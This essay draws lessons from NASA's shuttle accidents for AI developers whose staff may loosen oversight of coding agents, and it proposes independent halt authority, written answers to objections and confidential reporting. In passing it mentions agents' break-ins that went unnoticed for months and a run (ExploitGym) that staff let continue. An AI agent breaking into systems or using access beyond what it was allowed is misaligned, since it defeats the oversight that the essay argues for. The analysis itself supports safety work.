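NASA's staff knew the lessons of Challenger, but one of the reforms that followed it made foam strikes easier to ignore. NASA had begun to label familiar problems "in-family" so that people would concentrate on unfamiliar ones, and foam strikes got less attention because they had happened before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found no series of increasingly worried messages about foam like the one the booster engineers had sent before Challenger.

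*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the Board's report that covers NASA as an organization, attributes some of this to pride. The Moon landings had left NASA with a "can-do" culture and staff who saw it as a "perfect place", and managers became less able to accept criticism. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had estimated the shuttle's reliability at 97% to 99%. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had reduced the risk more than fivefold. He called the record of success "a testament to the quality and dedication" of the people who ran the program. Columbia was the second shuttle lost in 113 flights, which put the shuttle's reliability at 98.2%.

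We can't tell from this case how much NASA's can-do culture contributed. Over about a decade, the shuttle program's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power and its workforce had shrunk from about 30,000 to 17,500, while a space station deadline left almost no slack in the schedule. People with no special commitment might have neglected the foam under those conditions too. Commitment also led NASA's staff to ground shuttles, sometimes for months, over problems they recognized as deadly, such as faulty wiring, but it didn't help them recognize the danger of the foam.

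The Board described NASA's belief that it had a strong safety culture as a "blind spot". People at an AI developer with a large safety team could make the same mistake if they took their colleagues' dedication as evidence that the company's agents were under control.

### Commitment to avoiding failure

Commitment can also keep people alert. Beginning in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, where people did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later wrote that staff in such high reliability organizations treat small anomalies as symptoms of a wider problem and distrust simple explanations. In an emergency, they let the person who knows most decide, whatever that person's rank.

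The staff of these organizations are committed to avoiding failure, whereas NASA's can-do culture was about achieving a goal. Many people at AI developers are committed to both. An engineer who took the job because she feared an AI catastrophe has probably thought harder than most about how an agent could mislead her. She may also be more willing to stop a valuable run than someone who mainly wants to finish a product.

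The Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good safety records, so they couldn't show how many equally committed organizations had accidents. Feedback is also much faster on an aircraft carrier, where the crew learns within seconds whether a landing worked. AI developers took months to discover some of their agents' break-ins.

Many AI company staff do take catastrophic risk seriously. The letter Leike signed, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to make slowing automated AI development possible. The first 1,134 signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, which is much larger than the other two companies. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist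 Jakub Pachocki, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, were among them.

Signing didn't commit anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories didn't call for a pause and argued that no single company or country can slow things down alone. A company could use the same argument to justify continuing until everyone else agrees to stop. In August, Anthropic distinguished industry-wide coordination from a single company's decisions to put safety ahead of speed. Limits on what agents may do mostly fall into the second category, so a company can set them without waiting for its rivals.

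Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence because the company gave up time on frontier work. It postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety-related projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's leaders wouldn't have done this if they always put staying at the frontier first.

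Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, though there had been incidents over the summer. He announced it 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, so a reputation for caution may also have had commercial value. And a company can postpone training a new model while its staff give existing models more authority.

### People who left

Barkett and colleagues write that several public accounts by former staff describe standards eroding over a series of deployments in which nothing visibly went wrong. This is very close to Vaughan's description of NASA. They name three former employees who left OpenAI: Leike; Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly; and William Saunders, who testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024.

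Saunders was committed to the mission. He writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he spent three years on OpenAI teams that were preparing for AI systems smarter than most humans. He told senators that there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

If these accounts are right, employing committed people wasn't enough to maintain standards. But commitment didn't stop these three from noticing the problem and giving up their jobs. They aren't a random sample, because people who thought the standards were fine had no reason to resign or testify. They also left in 2024, before staff gave agents anything like today's authority. Leike's complaint that OpenAI put "shiny products" first suggests that production pressure mattered more than belief in the mission.

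### Money and deadlines

Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record. An employee with many shares has a financial reason to want fast progress, whether or not she thinks it protects humanity. She might leave an agent running overnight for that reason, as might an engineer at any other company whose share price depends on the next release. Owning shares can also make employees more careful, because a serious incident could lower the share price.

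Belief and money are hard to separate, partly because early employees may have more of both. Researchers could compare staff who have sold or given away most of their shares with similar colleagues who have kept theirs. If money matters most, those who kept their shares should respond more strongly to anything that affects the share price. If the mission matters most, both groups should loosen their checks when a rival they consider dangerous moves ahead. Deadline pressure should make people, including contractors who own no shares, less careful just before a release, whatever they believe. Nobody appears to have published the data these comparisons need.

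### Comparing insiders with other engineers

To isolate an insider effect, researchers would need to compare engineers at AI developers with similarly experienced engineers at other software firms who use the same agent for similar tasks. The two groups' sandboxes would also have to match, because an engineer whose agent can't reach anything important can safely check less. Researchers could then measure how often each group uses auto-approve, which credentials they give their agents and how many planted errors they notice.

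Insiders would be drifting if they gave agents more freedom than the measured error rate justified, or kept giving them the same freedom after the rate rose. Using auto-approve more often than outsiders wouldn't by itself be drift, since insiders may know better when an agent is reliable.

If 50% of insiders and 40% of other engineers usually relied on auto-approve, the study would need only about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To find out whether commitment to the mission caused the difference, researchers could ask engineers about their beliefs before they join an AI developer and track how their habits change afterwards.

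No published data allow this comparison. Anthropic may be closest to having such data, because both its staff and its customers use Claude Code, but it hasn't published auto-approve rates for its staff.

### Authority to halt

Telling committed people to care more about safety probably won't help, because they already care. Barkett and colleagues recommend a safety organization that can halt a deployment and can't be overruled by the managers who want to ship.

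NASA's history shows what can happen without an independent safety group. After Challenger, the Presidential Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA created the office but withheld that authority, and that safety staff elsewhere in the agency still relied on the programs they oversaw for funding. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety group one of "three keys" needed to approve a launch. NASA still had no such group when Columbia launched the following January. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but only listened and agreed.

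The US Navy's experience suggests that independence can work. After losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, the Navy started a program called SUBSAFE. Under SUBSAFE, the manager responsible for a submarine can't waive a safety requirement unless separate engineering and safety authorities agree. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat in the previous half-century, but it has lost none certified under SUBSAFE. The program also brought stricter rules on design, materials and record-keeping, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from independence.

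At an AI developer, an independent group could revoke an agent's credentials or stop a run. Such a group might have stopped OpenAI's ExploitGym run on 27 June, when on-call staff let it continue. But a separate reporting line may not be enough if the group's members also believe that delay is dangerous. Including people from outside the AI industry could reduce this problem.

### Written answers to objections

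Barkett and colleagues also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and let staff raise them outside the chain of command. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted images of its wing. Managers canceled one request because it hadn't gone through the proper channels, and asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without telling them how. The engineers couldn't show there was a danger without the images. If managers had had to answer in writing, they would have had to explain why they were so sure there was no danger.

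NASA later handled a similar objection much better. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety formally opposed the next shuttle launch because of the risk from foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them and explained publicly that the crew could wait on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Anyone could examine the objection and his answer. The flight went well, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right.

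There is little evidence on how often written answers prevent accidents. Written answers also can't help if nobody objects, which is more likely in a group where everyone shares the same beliefs.

### No-fault reporting

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, was created in response to a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing 92 people. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

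Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety incidents in confidence. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if people report them within ten days. Workers have filed more than two million reports, which the program's staff use to warn airlines, airports and manufacturers about hazards. Flying has become far safer over this period, but better aircraft and training also contributed. Because people choose what to report, the reports can't show how common a problem is.

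AI developers could set up a similar system run by an outside body. An engineer who had approved a command using a colleague's access token could then warn other companies without fear of punishment. Committed staff may especially need confidentiality if they worry that a report could damage a company they believe in.

But people rarely report what they consider normal. NASA set up a confidential reporting system for its own staff after Challenger, and foam strikes still became routine. Ruth wouldn't report her agent's overnight runs either, because she doesn't think of them as incidents. To find practices like hers, a company would have to search its agents' logs instead of waiting for reports.
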